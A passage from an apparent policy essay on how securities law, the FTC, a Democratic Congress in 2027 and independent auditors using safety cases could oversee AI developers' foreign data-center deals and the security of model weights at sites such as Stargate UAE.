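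An evaluator inside the company could learn things that no customer could, such as whether managers shortened a test because a model was late. The terms each company offers will determine whether the evaluator could also read a lease with G42 or visit the site. So far both companies have presented these evaluators as a check on how they develop models, but they could easily let them see where the weights are too.

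### Investors and the FTC

Securities law covers partners better than any AI law does, as Anthropic's prospectus shows. A listed company must describe its material risks and normally file its most important contracts, though it may black out some terms. It must also report a material cyber attack within four business days of deciding that the attack is material. Shareholders can sue if the prospectus was misleading.

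Shareholders can sue for their own losses, however, and that determines what the company tells them. They might gain from a deal that made a model easier to steal, if the deal brought cheap power and the theft never became public. They can't replace Anthropic's management, because the founders control the vote. Disclosure helps mainly by giving journalists, officials and competitors facts they can use.

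The FTC can demand the rest, as it did for its earlier report on cloud partnerships. An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating the AI industry again. Axios reported that this inquiry concerns AI safety and began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The agency can act against a company that deceives the public about its safety practices. Whether the current inquiry covers partners isn't public.

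### Congress from January 2027

Once the Democrats take over on 3 January, their committees can ask about the partner, the site and the model together, and question the officials who approved the chips. Morrison Foerster's *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026) predicts scrutiny of chip exports, foreign investment in sensitive technology, and foreign business ties with the Trump family. The Abu Dhabi campus involves all three.

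Holland & Knight's *The Table Is Set* (2026) warns that if federal agencies refuse to hand over records, congressional committees may ask private parties for the matching emails and meeting notes. Oracle or Nvidia would find it harder than the Commerce Department to claim executive privilege. The National Law Review's *Preparing for Congressional Oversight in the 120th Congress* lists Trump-linked cryptocurrency ventures and their possible influence on chip approvals as a likely subject of investigation.

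Congress will probably investigate Nvidia first. After Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang, lawmakers from both parties demanded to know which officials had advised the board. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) quotes Republican Senator John Curtis asking, "Who in our government weighed in?" Huang was due to give a recorded interview to three House committees on 1 December, while Republicans still ran them. Interest in AI developers' conduct is also growing. The National Law Review's *Business Planning Regarding the Coming Congressional Investigations in 2027* reports that some committee leaders have already asked AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress.

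Congress can investigate much more easily than it can force change. For example, a committee could publish the security terms of the Abu Dhabi lease but couldn't cancel the lease. Morrison Foerster's lawyers expect many subpoenas but few court cases to enforce them, because the cases are difficult and the two sides usually bargain. They also think comprehensive AI legislation is unlikely. The Democrats were heading for at least 54 seats in the Senate and more than 250 in the House, while overriding a veto takes 67 and 290 votes if every member votes.

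### What has to stay secret

Developers reply that their contracts and security measures must stay confidential. They have a point about security, since a public list of the rooms that hold a model's weights, the guards' shifts and the network limits would save a spy months of work. The case for keeping commercial terms secret is weaker. A supplier that learns what its rivals charge can raise its own price, but the public has little reason to protect OpenAI's bargaining position, and Anthropic has published its main commitments.

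Congress is a poor place to settle this because companies should assume that anything they give a committee will become public, as Morrison Foerster warns. An auditor who sees everything and publishes only conclusions would be better. OpenAI's security assessors already work this way, but a standard security audit mainly checks that a company's controls work as described and doesn't show that they would stop a foreign intelligence service.

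A safety case would require more. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. For an AI model, the context could include the data center where it is held. OpenAI might have to argue, for example, that G42's staff can't copy a particular model at Stargate UAE, and support each step with evidence. The auditor would try to find flaws in the argument.

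Here is roughly what an auditor could examine in private, and what it could safely publish:

| What the auditor would see | What the public would learn |
|---|---|
| The register of every place that holds weights | Which countries hold frontier models, and the lowest security level among the sites |
| Leases and agreements with the host government | Whether the host may enter the server rooms, and what happens if it does |
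| Where the decryption keys are, and who can issue them | Whether the developer can lock the model from outside the host country |
| Investor and cloud contracts | Whether any partner must be consulted about a release, or can delay one |
| Board papers on new sites | Whether the board considered theft, seizure and attack before it approved the site |

None of these findings would help a thief much. Iran knows where Stargate UAE is, and China can assume that OpenAI keeps valuable models in its largest buildings. A poor rating might attract attackers, so the auditor could give the developer three months to fix a weakness before publishing it.

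The auditor would need to be someone the developer can't easily replace. Anthropic's trust has to approve the company's reviewers, which is better than leaving the choice to managers, but the company still selects them. A foreign site is harder to audit because the host government decides who gets a visa and who enters the building. The US government could make an auditor's visit a condition of G42's renewal in April, so that both the developer and its host would have something to lose by refusing.
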